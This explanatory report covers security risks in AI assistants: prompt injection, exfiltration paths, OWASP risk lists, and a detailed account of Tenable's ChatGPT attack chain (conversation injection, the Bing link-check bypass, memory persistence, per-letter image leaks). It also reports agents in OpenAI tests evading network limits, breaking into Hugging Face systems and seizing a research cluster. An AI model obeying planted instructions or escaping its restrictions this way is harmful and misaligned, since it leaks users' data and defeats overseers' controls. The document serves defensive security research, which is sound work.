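# Security risks of fast-growing AI products: how new features and rapid adoption outrun review by vendors and regulators

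## What AI assistants can now do and how fast they spread

An AI assistant answers typed or spoken requests using a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022. In its first months, ChatGPT could draw only on what the model had learned in training and what the user typed. Since then, OpenAI and its competitors have connected their assistants to the web, users' mail and files, shops, and websites where users have accounts. These connections let an assistant do new kinds of harm, such as sending private data to a stranger or spending the user's money. The security problem is whether vendors and regulators can examine each new connection before large numbers of people depend on it.

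### How an assistant works

A language model does not itself keep a record of earlier requests, so for each new one the vendor's software assembles a single long text, called the context, and feeds it to the model. The context usually opens with the vendor's instructions on how the assistant should behave and which tools it has. A tool is a function the model can call, such as searching the web, sending an email or saving a memory. Any facts the assistant has stored about the user come next, followed by the conversation so far and the latest request.

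The model responds with more text, which is either an answer for the user or a tool call, a short structured line that names a function and the values to pass to it. The model cannot search the web by itself. Ordinary software around it recognises the call, carries it out and adds the result to the context, and then the model runs again on the longer text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes two early research methods for getting models to do this. Toolformer trained a model to choose which function to call, when, and with what values. ReAct had the model alternate written reasoning with actions, reading the result of each action before taking the next. An agent is an AI assistant that repeats this loop many times to reach a goal, with little supervision.

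Suppose a user asks for a lentil soup recipe for six, and the assistant has a stored note that this person dislikes celery. On the first run, the model's context holds the vendor's instructions, the note and the request. The model calls the search tool, and the software adds the results to the context. On the second run, the model makes a call to open one of the pages, and the software adds the page's full text. On the third run, the model writes the recipe, scaled up and without celery. By then, much of the text in the context comes from a stranger's website, and it reaches the model in the same form as the user's request.

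### Attack surface and indirect prompt injection

A system's "attack surface" is all the points at which an outsider can feed something into it or get something out of it. A chatbot that receives only its user's typing has a small attack surface, and each new source of text or new tool enlarges it.

Suppose the owner of the soup page has added a line of white text on a white background, telling any AI that reads the page to recommend serving the soup in a blue bowl. The user never sees the line, but the assistant's answer ends by recommending a blue bowl. This is a harmless case of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content the assistant will read, so that it follows the attacker instead of the user. The search tool and the web page both worked as their makers intended. If the owner had instead hidden an instruction to send them the user's latest emails,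 and the assistant had tools to read and send mail, the same mechanism could have led to exfiltration, the sending of private data to an attacker.

Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in 2023 and gave the first systematic account of it. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the user, typing instructions to get round a chatbot's rules or reveal its hidden instructions. The 2023 paper showed that a third party who never interacts with the assistant can plant text that affects other people's sessions. The text can sit on a web page or in public code until an assistant retrieves it. It can also arrive by email, or a user can unknowingly copy it from a website and paste it in. An attacker can also hide it in an image, or plant a short instruction that makes the assistant fetch a longer one. The researchers adapted existing classifications of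 cyber threats to describe the consequences, and found a counterpart for most of the threats, from data theft and fraud to malicious software that spreads from user to user.

The researchers tried the attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built. A Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could read whatever page the user had open, and instructions hidden from the user on that page changed the model's behaviour. These were proofs of concept and were not used against real victims. They showed that the attacks were possible on products of the time, but did not measure how often they would succeed.

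According to the paper, an attacker might not need to script an attack in detail, because a model given only a goal could work out some of the steps. If so, a more capable model is also more useful to an attacker, provided it follows the planted instruction. The paper also describes how an injection could outlast a session if the assistant copied it into a memory, and could spread through an email assistant that both reads and sends messages. ChatGPT had no built-in memory or mail connector of its own in 2023, but it now has both.

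### What vendors added, and when

ChatGPT has the clearest chronology because OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) date nearly every change. The table is based on these notes, except for the launch of ChatGPT agent, which MacRumors (2025) reported the same day. In the table, a connector is a link that lets an assistant read or act in another service, and deep research is a mode in which ChatGPT searches many sources and writes a long report.

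| Date | Addition to ChatGPT | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2023 | Plugins and experimental web browsing, for a waitlist; beta for Plus subscribers from 12 May | Text from live websites and outside services enters the context |
| 13 February 2024 | Memory, for a small test group; most Plus subscribers from 29 April | Facts carry over between conversations |
| 14 January 2025 | Scheduled tasks | ChatGPT runs at a set time, with no fresh request |
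| May–June 2025 | Connectors for deep research, including Gmail and Google Drive | Private mail and files enter the context |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | ChatGPT operates websites itself |
| 12–13 August 2025 | Gmail, calendar and contacts in ordinary chat | ChatGPT consults them without the user selecting them each time |
| 29 September 2025 | Instant Checkout, for US users buying from Etsy sellers | Purchases inside the conversation |
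| 25 August 2026 | Tasks on websites that need a login; tasks that start when an email arrives | ChatGPT can fill in forms inside a user's accounts; outside events can set it to work |
| 29 September 2026 | Dots | Always-on personal agents |

A feature's launch date is a poor guide to security exposure. In July 2026, OpenAI opened a new plugin directory that included Gmail, Slack and GitHub. The Decoder's report on the opening quoted Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, admitting that the 2023 plugins "didn't work at all because the models weren't ready". A feature that barely works attracts few users and is a poor target. The weakness of the models therefore probably made some connections less risky for a while than the feature list suggested, but it no longer does.

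In 2024, ChatGPT's memory was a list of saved facts, which users could add to by asking. In April 2025, OpenAI let it draw on past conversations as well, using a background process named "dreaming" that picks out useful information from the chat history, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* (2026). Users therefore no longer decide item by item what ChatGPT remembers. Free users got a version of this feature in June 2025.

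OpenAI released its first browser agent, Operator, in early 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month. Browser agents read and operate websites inside a browser. ChatGPT agent combined Operator with deep research and gave the model a virtual computer with two kinds of browser, a command line and access to connectors (BGR, *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide*, 2025). The August 2026 release let ChatGPT act inside users' accounts. OpenAI's examples were filling in passport renewal forms and checking the price of an X-ray through an insurance portal. The user enters the password on the site's login screen, where the model cannot see it, and the session may stay signed in for later tasks. OpenAI states that ChatGPT always asks for confirmation before a consequential action such as a payment.

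Over the same period, assistants became less dependent on the user being present. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks across connected apps and files that can run on a schedule or a trigger. Since 25 August, that trigger can be a new Gmail message. If a user has set up such a task, an outsider who knows their address can now start the assistant reading by sending an email. The assistant still waits for the user before taking actions that need approval.

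Personal agents combine these abilities in one product. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. Meta says it opens a browser, fills out forms, makes purchases, remembers what matters to a person and keeps working after the user closes the app. OpenAI's Dots followed three weeks later, each with its own computer in the cloud. A Dot can connect to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services and sign in to websites with saved passwords, according to RTTNews's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). US Plus subscribers can also authorise it to buy things. A Dot's memory is harder to correct than ordinary ChatGPT's because users cannot delete individual memories and must delete the whole Dot to clear them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*.

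### How fast people took them up

ChatGPT had one million users five days after launch, and the bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023. OpenAI later published weekly figures, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 collected in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Weekly users doubled every six to nine months, from 100 million in November 2023 to 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. Growth then slowed, with weekly users reaching one billion at the end of August 2026 and 1.2 billion that autumn. More than 100 million of them pay.

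ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users faster than any other app. It took three years, while Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Google Maps each took between five and eight, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). User totals may somewhat overstate the number of people, because one person can have several accounts and devices. A study by OpenAI acknowledges that this can produce duplicates, as Radar Digital noted in *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026).

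Muse started more slowly than ChatGPT had, but quickly for a product that requests so much access. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated about 2.8 million downloads in the first two weeks, as reported in The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors on the third-quarter earnings call that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). Download and account totals differ partly because people can also use Muse on the web or through WhatsApp without downloading its app.

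About a quarter of Muse's more than 10 million users engage with it every day, mostly for shopping, Asianet Newsable reported in *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. That is some 2.5 million people a day. Asianet Newsable also reported that Meta is building capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years. Muse users may give it access to their email and a means of payment in the first week, whereas early ChatGPT users only typed in questions.

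The best available guide to how fast Dots spread is who was eligible to use them. At launch, OpenAI offered them only to subscribers on its more expensive plans and to business customers on its Enterprise plan, for whom they were a beta that was off by default. On 2 December 2026, nine weeks after launch, OpenAI began opening them to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, and to eligible plans in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. By then, according to RTTNews, Enterprise access was on by default.

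### Why scale matters

A rough formula connects these figures to harm:

victims per day = users per day × chance of meeting planted content × attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. In an invented example, ten million people use an assistant each day, one in 10,000 of them makes a request that brings planted content into the assistant's context, and the attack works 1% of the time. Each day, a thousand people encounter the content and ten become victims. At the same rates, a billion daily users would mean a thousand victims a day, while a trial with a thousand testers would produce one victim in about three years. A small trial could therefore easily end without an incident, and the vendor would learn almost nothing from it about what will happen after launch.

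The second term, the chance of meeting planted content, depends on how much the assistant reads. If the assistant in the example opens five pages a day for each of its ten million users, and an always-on agent opens a hundred, that chance rises about twentyfold. The number of victims then rises from ten to 200, even if the model and the number of users stay the same. The terms are also linked, because attackers have more reason to plant content for a product that many people use. The number of victims may therefore grow faster than the number of users. If a vendor halves the success rate while its user base doubles, the number of victims at best stays the same.

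ChatGPT, Muse and Dots are hosted services, so the model and most of the software around it run on the vendor's computers. Programs that people install themselves exist in many versions, and some owners go years without updating them. In a hosted service, a flaw can reach every user of a feature on the same day, although vendors often limit this by releasing features to small groups first. The vendor can also remove the flaw for everyone at once. On 3 July 2023, OpenAI switched off web browsing in ChatGPT because the chatbot could reproduce the full text of a page on request, and it restored the feature on 27 September. That case involved no attacker, but a vendor can respond to a security flaw in the same way once it knows about it. Until then, the number of victims grows, by a thousand a day in the larger version of the invented example, and a later fix does not recover data that has already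 leaked.

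## Why ordinary software security does not cover them

Over several decades, programmers have developed ways to stop an outsider's input from taking over a program. These methods assume that a program can keep code and data apart, that it can check input against a fixed format, that it acts only for its authorised user, that a patched flaw stays closed, and that reviewers can examine each component separately. None of these assumptions is safe to make about AI assistants, mainly because the model receives instructions and data as one text.

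### Keeping code and data apart

SQL is the language most programs use to query databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by surname, and its code pastes whatever the customer types into an SQL command. In an attack called SQL injection, a customer types a surname followed by a further command, which the database can then run too, letting the customer read or delete other people's orders. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the database a command with a gap for the surname and supplies the surname separately, so the database treats whatever fills the gap as a value to look up. Nobody has to recognise an attack, so this also stops attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

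In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, warns against taking the comparison further. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues there that parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model doesn't make that distinction, because it only predicts the next piece of text. When a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, the request and the CV form one sequence. David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as they can prevent SQL injection.

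The NCSC has changed its view of prompt injection. Two years earlier, it had suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the generative AI project at the security non-profit OWASP, told ReversingLabs that practitioners had once expected to avoid prompt injection with enough care, as they do SQL injection, but were wrong.

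Developers can put labels around untrusted text and train a model to give the user's instructions priority. Both measures help, but a label is just more text in the same sequence, and training makes the model less likely to obey a stranger but does not rule it out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, reports that persistent attackers have kept getting around such labels. The paper also points out that strictly separating instructions from untrusted text would make agents less useful. An agent that has to use an unfamiliar booking service must read and follow the instructions on the service's website.

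David C worries that developers who expect a fix like the one for SQL injection will build systems that depend on it. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when most websites relied on databases and few were protected. It took a decade of breaches to bring in safer defaults. Companies are now adding generative AI to most of their applications, so a similar wave of breaches could follow.

### Checking input against a format

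A date field can reject anything that is not a date, but an email assistant has to accept any text a person might send, in any language, so a format check would reject almost nothing. A developer can block known attack phrases, but David C advises against relying on this because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

The text of a document does not always contain enough information to decide whether an instruction in it is legitimate. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." This is a legitimate command if the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, but if the user asked for a summary, the assistant should only report the sentence. A filter that checks the document without the user's request cannot tell these cases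 apart.

A model may also be able to read text that a filter cannot. Chang and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a user asked Anthropic's Claude to follow the setup steps in a PDF. Claude refused to run a destructive command written in plain text, but decoded and ran one that a researcher had disguised with two simple encodings. The disguised command would have been meaningless characters to a filter that could not decode it.

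### Acting only for the authorised user

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the software architect Norm Hardy told a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler translates source code into a form the computer can run. According to a University of Texas lecture of the same name, this one recorded each customer's usage in a billing file, which it had permission to change and ordinary users did not. It also let users choose a file for its debugging notes. If a user entered the billing file's name, the operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there. It did, so the compiler overwrote the bills.

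A confused deputy is a program tricked in this way into misusing its own authority. The access check worked, but it tested the compiler's permissions even though the user had chosen the file. Hardy's remedy was "capabilities", under which whoever names a file must also hand over the right to use it. A user with no right to change the billing file could not pass that right to the compiler.

An assistant with access to someone's mail is also a deputy, but this remedy is hard to apply to it. The user has deliberately given it the right to read and send mail. If a stranger's email contains an instruction to forward the inbox and the assistant complies, it uses the user's permission for the stranger's benefit. To distinguish the stranger's request from the user's, the surrounding software would have to know which part of the context led to the tool call, but tool calls do not record this. David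 C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". On this view, a developer should assume that anyone who can place text in the context can use every tool the model has, and should limit the tools accordingly.

### Closing a flaw for good

A programmer can fix an SQL injection flaw by replacing the faulty line with a parameterised query, and the fix lasts until somebody changes the code. Because a model has no faulty line to replace, the vendor can only retrain it or add a filter until the reported attack stops working, but a reworded version may still succeed. Testing the fix is also harder because a model's output varies from run to run. An attack that succeeds one time in twenty will usually fail if a tester tries it only once.

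Willison lists 14 products in which data theft by prompt injection came to light between April 2023 and February 2025, including ones from Google, Microsoft, Slack and Anthropic. ChatGPT appears three times: the chatbot itself in April 2023, its plugins a month later, and the browser agent Operator in February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws quickly, usually by closing the channel through which the data left. This stops data from leaving that way, but the model is still vulnerable to the same kind of instruction, so the attack can work again when a later feature provides another way out.

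### Reviewing the parts separately

Much of ordinary security consists of boundaries between components, such as the same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops one website from reading another's data. An assistant can carry information across these boundaries because it has legitimate access to both sides. Chang and colleagues describe a demonstration that began with an instruction in a single spreadsheet cell. When the user asked a command-line assistant about one customer, the model gathered data from other rows and wrote it into its answer as a control code, which a terminal program acts on instead of displaying. Apple's Terminal responded by looking up an internet address with the data in its name, which sent the data off the computer. The spreadsheet stored text, the model wrote text and Terminal acted on a control code, as each was designed to do.

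In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) identifies this as a general property of agents: the harm comes from a combination of actions, each authorised by the user or vendor. Chu divides an agent into seven layers, such as memory and tools, and proves that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The proof assumes the layers have separate trust boundaries, so a monitor that watches several together could detect more.

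Under Willison's "lethal trifecta" test, a combination of tools is dangerous if it gives an assistant access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker needs the untrusted content to reach the model and the outward channel to extract the data. An assistant with all three is vulnerable to data theft even if every tool works as intended.

A single connector can supply all three parts of the trifecta. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, offered one that could read bug reports filed by anyone, open private code and publish proposed changes. Researchers showed that a planted bug report could make an agent copy private material into a public proposal. A mail connector comes close, because an inbox holds private messages and strangers can send mail to it. Users can also assemble the trifecta by combining tools from different companies,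 and it is possible that no vendor has reviewed the combination.

### Counting the paths

The trifecta also shows how quickly features add up. If an assistant has s sources of untrusted text, d private data stores and o outward channels, then

possible paths for stolen data = s × d × o

Suppose an assistant reads incoming mail and shared documents, can search the user's mailbox and file storage, and can send email. It has two sources of outside content, two stores of private data and one outward channel, which makes 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 paths by which data could leak. The vendor then adds a calendar, which holds private appointments and accepts invitations from strangers. The calendar is both a source and a store, so there are now 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 paths. Later, a different team lets answers display images from any web address. Image requests can carry data in the address, so they are a second outward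 channel and raise the total to 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 paths.

If each team had compared its own feature with the original product, the calendar team would have found five new paths and the image team four. Together, the two features actually add 14. The other five paths need both features, so neither review would have found them. The formula also shows why vendors close outward channels, since the total is zero when o is zero.

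The count gives every path equal weight, although one might lead to a shopping list and another to tax records, and some may work far more often than others or need the user's approval. It also leaves out attacks that combine sources. In a demonstration against the coding agent Devin, one web page made the agent start a server exposing its files and sent it to a second page, which made it open that server to the internet. Checking each page separately could have missed the attack.

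People also overlook some of the ways data can leave a system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran "ping", which tests whether another computer is reachable, without asking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a researcher sent out secret keys by putting them in the name of the computer that ping had to look up. Anyone who relied on Claude Code's approval rules to list the ways data could leave would have missed this one.

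The formula also leaves out attacks that don't steal data. Chang and colleagues give the example of an invoice with a planted instruction to report a total of $50 instead of $500. An assistant that obeys misleads its user without sending data anywhere.

### What the OWASP lists cover

Developers who want a checklist often start with OWASP's lists of the ten most serious risks. OWASP (2026) released the third edition of its list for language-model applications in August. The table compares it with the 2025 edition, using the rankings in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

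| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals private or confidential data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Models, data, tools or libraries from outside are compromised |
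| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone alters training or stored data to change the model's behaviour |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests use up excessive computing power or money |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | False output looks credible enough to act on |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Users can extract the vendor's instructions, tool descriptions or other hidden text |
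| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The numerical indexes used to look up text have flaws |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

Earlier editions of OWASP's ranking relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Practitioners put prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's explanation is that developers work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

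A low count could also mean that attackers seldom bother with prompt injection, or that the databases record it badly. There is some evidence for bad records. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied GitHub's security advisories, which are public notices of flaws in shared code. The standard form has no field for whether a language model was involved. When the researchers classified 100 advisories by hand, they found prompt injection in 18, often together with an ordinary coding flaw.

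In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list of ten risks for agents, including hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory, forged messages between agents, and failures that spread from one system to the next. In the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) say that none of these risks is theoretical, but they name a case for only six of the ten, and one of those, the GitHub case, was a demonstration. The older list, according to its 2026 edition, covers models as components of an application, while the agent list covers models that act. According to Invicti, OWASP says that neither list is complete without the other.

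Both lists have gaps even when used together. Chu objects that classifications by type of attack do not show a designer which component is vulnerable, or whether an attack takes effect at once or weeks later. This objection applies less to the agent list, which has separate entries for memory and for messages between agents. The older list still has a single entry for prompt injection, but Chang and colleagues distinguish nine ways these attacks vary, each of which affects which defences work. A ranking also treats risks one at a time, but 37 of the 100 advisories that Shifat and colleagues classified belonged under more than one OWASP heading.

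### How much of the problem is new

Much of the problem is arguably that developers have neglected old security practices. Shifat and colleagues collected 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related software, and found no new type of coding weakness. The most common were familiar ones, such as letting outside input run as code or as a system command, and eleven advisories involved SQL injection. In the hand-classified sample, several services did not check who was calling critical functions (authentication). Meta's Muse also had an authentication flaw.

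Some attacks on agents also look like failures to apply old rules. One is least privilege, which gives each program only the permissions its task requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that agents typically have access to all their tools, whether or not the task needs them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven published attacks on agents and finds that each breaks at least one established principle and that all eleven let information flow where it should not.

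The same paper discusses an incident with no outside attacker. During internal tests at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents got round network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained control of an OpenAI research cluster. The restrictions blocked direct connections but let the shared service make requests on the agents' behalf, a mistake that a security engineer would recognise in any system.

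Academic researchers may have added to the neglect. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About two-thirds concerned manipulation of what the model reads, and under 5% concerned problems that arise when it acts, such as misuse of tools.

However, the advisories are weaker evidence than they first appear. They record defects in code and are classified using a catalogue of coding weaknesses, so a study of them was unlikely to find a flaw in how models treat text. In ten of the 100 hand-classified cases, prompt injection occurred together with excessive agency. In one of these, an attacker's text influenced what the model passed to a tool, and the tool ran it as a command. Ordinary input checks in the tool would have stopped that, but they would not stop the same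 attacker from getting the model to send a well-formed email to the wrong person.

The old principles are also hard to apply to agents. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, but an agent gets its task from the user's instructions, and the task may change as it works. Security software can also label data as secret or untrusted and follow the labels through a program, but nobody can yet reliably trace which inputs shaped a model's output. The safe assumption is that the output carries every label found in the model's context. An assistant that has read one private file and one web page must then treat everything it writes as both secret and untrusted, and under strict rules it could send almost nothing.

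Second Thoughts' *We’re In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* compares AI agents to Windows 95, in which any program could do nearly anything to any file. Microsoft replaced that design instead of fixing it, moving users to a different one over several years. It could do so because engineers already knew how to build a secure operating system. The article argues that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to design a secure general-purpose agent that reads untrusted text.

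## Searching the web and reading pages

Even if no one can make a model reliably ignore planted instructions, a vendor can keep the model that reads web pages away from the user's private data. ChatGPT's web search worked roughly this way in 2025. In November of that year, the security company Tenable published *HackedGPT*, which describes this separation and seven vulnerabilities and techniques that together bypassed it. All the attacks were proofs of concept, and Tenable used its own blogs and websites.

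### How ChatGPT answers a question from the web

When a user asks about a local hiking club, for example, the main model calls a search tool, sometimes with several reworded queries. The tool returns a list of websites with short extracts, and the model opens a page only if the extracts don't contain the answer.

Tenable concluded from its experiments that ChatGPT has a second model read opened pages instead of the main model. The second model identifies itself as SearchGPT and has no access to the user's memories or conversation. In one test, the user had a saved request for emojis in every response, and SearchGPT answered without them. SearchGPT's answer then returns to the main conversation, where ChatGPT either passes it on unchanged or rewrites it to fit the question.

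OpenAI presumably separated SearchGPT from the model that held the user's memories to limit the damage from indirect prompt injection, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*. Tenable found that planted instructions worked very easily on SearchGPT, but a hijacked SearchGPT would have no private data to leak. The design kept two parts of the lethal trifecta, untrusted content and private data, in different models. The weak point was SearchGPT's answer, which it wrote after reading an untrusted page and which went straight into the other model's context.

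### Three ways in

An attacker could plant instructions for SearchGPT in a blog's comment section. Tenable tested this by writing dummy blog posts, leaving an instruction in the comments and asking ChatGPT to summarise the page. SearchGPT followed the instruction. The attacker doesn't need to control the site, so one person could leave the same text under many popular articles. On its own, this flaw is modest, because the user has to ask about that particular page and the attacker can only corrupt the summary.

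Tenable then showed that an attack can work without the user choosing the page. It built sites on niche topics, including a joke site about its own team, the "LLM Ninjas". A search engine would be less likely to index a page that contained only a planted instruction, so Tenable's server identified SearchGPT by technical details of its requests and sent the instruction only to SearchGPT. When someone asked ChatGPT about the LLM Ninjas, it found the site and followed the instruction. This was a zero-click attack, since the victim had only asked a question. But Tenable had chosen a subject with almost no competing pages, so the test does not show that an attacker could reach the top results for a common question.

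The simplest route was a link to ChatGPT with a question written into the web address. When a user clicked it, ChatGPT opened and automatically submitted the question as if the user had typed it. The text went directly to the main model, so the separation between the two models did not help. The attack still resembled ordinary phishing, since it needed a click and the question appeared on the screen. But according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), the attacker could make the visible question look innocent by asking for a summary of a malicious website, and could also choose which model would answer.

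### From the second model to the first

SearchGPT could not read the memories, so Tenable planted text telling it to end its answer with an instruction for ChatGPT, which could read them. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT reread the conversation, found the instruction in what looked like its own earlier reply, and followed it. Tenable calls this "conversation injection".

A user would normally notice a strange instruction at the end of an answer, but a display bug on ChatGPT's website could hide it. When the site showed a block of computer code, it left out everything after the first word of the block's opening line. The model still read the missing text. A vendor that received a report of only this bug could reasonably treat it as cosmetic.

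### How links and images carry data out

Once an attacker controls a model that can read private data, they can use web addresses to get the data out. When a browser requests a page, it sends the whole address to the website, which usually records it in a log. If the assistant adds the user's phone number to the end of an address on the attacker's site, and the user's browser requests that address, the attacker can read the number in the log.

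A browser requests the address of an ordinary link when the user clicks it, but it requests the address of an image automatically to display the picture, which may be a single invisible dot. Messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack also fetch a preview of a linked page as soon as the message arrives. The security company PromptArmor has shown that an agent replying through such an app can therefore leak data without a click.

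Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the image problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft blocked such images in Bing Chat that May, while OpenAI added a first check, url_safe, in December, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. The check determined whether ChatGPT could show a link or image, based partly on whether the domain, the part of the address that names the site, was trusted.

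Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) describes an exception in this check, which always allowed addresses at bing.com, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's search results use bing.com tracking links that forward the browser to the listed site. Every site that Bing had indexed, including the attacker's, therefore also had a bing.com address that the check allowed.

Nobody can alter a Bing tracking link to add stolen data, so Tenable had Bing index a separate page for each letter of the alphabet. To send the word "Hello", ChatGPT would display the images for H, E, L, L and O, and the attacker would read the word from the order of the requests. This method is not fully reliable, because a browser may reuse a saved copy of an image instead of requesting it twice, which could lose the second L, and requests can arrive out of order.

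Lists of trusted domains have failed in other ways. Willison describes a demonstration against Salesforce's Agentforce, whose list still included an expired domain. The researchers registered the domain and collected sales contacts in their server's log. Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed outgoing traffic only to listed domains, but one of these was Anthropic's own service for developers. PromptArmor made the agent upload the user's files there with an attacker's access key, so the files went to the attacker's account.

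### What the chain achieved

"Individually, these flaws seem small," Tenable's Moshe Bernstein said, according to TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws*. Tenable combined them into four demonstrations on ChatGPT, each using GPT-4o, the newer GPT-5, or both.

| Demonstration | What happens | Shown on |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | A blog comment makes SearchGPT add a malicious link to its summary, and a Bing address gets the link past the check | GPT-4o and GPT-5 |
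| Data theft from a comment | SearchGPT passes hidden instructions to ChatGPT, which sends out private data through images after the user's next message | GPT-5 |
| Poisoned search | A niche question leads SearchGPT to a malicious site, and the site's instruction shapes the answer | GPT-4o and GPT-5 |
| Lasting data theft | ChatGPT saves a memory that makes it leak private data with every response | GPT-4o |

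The last demonstration uses the seventh finding to extend the attack beyond a single conversation. Tenable found that SearchGPT's answer could also make ChatGPT save a memory. Because ChatGPT reads its memories before each response, the leak would continue in new conversations days later, even if the original blog comment were deleted. ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" notice that might have alerted the user, but it shows the same notice for harmless memories.

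Closing the Bing exception would have helped most. Three of the four demonstrations relied on it and would have failed in the form that Tenable used. The poisoned search would still have worked, because it can mislead the user without sending data out.

### What OpenAI fixed

Tenable did most of its research on GPT-4o and stated in November 2025 that several of the attacks still worked on GPT-5. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features* reported that OpenAI had patched some of the findings. Neither listed which ones, but in Tenable's labelled demonstrations, planted comments, poisoned search results, conversation injection, the hidden text and the Bing exception each worked on GPT-5 in at least one test. Tenable showed the memory step only on GPT-4o, which does not prove that it failed on GPT-5.

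OpenAI's clearest repair was for the flaw involving a question inside a link. Tenable reported it on 15 April 2025, and by 30 April OpenAI had sent a fix to all users. A week later, Tenable found that the problem remained. On 11 July, three days before Tenable planned to publish, OpenAI replied that it had improved the link check and limited automatic submission, using information from the browser about where a request came from.

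The other two fixes are harder to date. Tenable sent OpenAI full reports of the Bing exception and the memory attack in December 2024, and OpenAI had fixed neither when Tenable published its advisories. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI tightened the link check around August 2025. Tenable does not date its GPT-5 tests, so it is unclear whether the Bing exception still worked after this change or whether Tenable had tested it earlier.

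OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) explains a stricter rule. It acknowledges that a list of trusted sites is not enough, because a trusted site may forward the browser elsewhere. ChatGPT now checks the exact address against an index of public pages, which OpenAI's crawler builds without access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT can load the address automatically if it is in the index. Otherwise, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. OpenAI uses the same mechanism for browsing in its Atlas web browser and in deep research.

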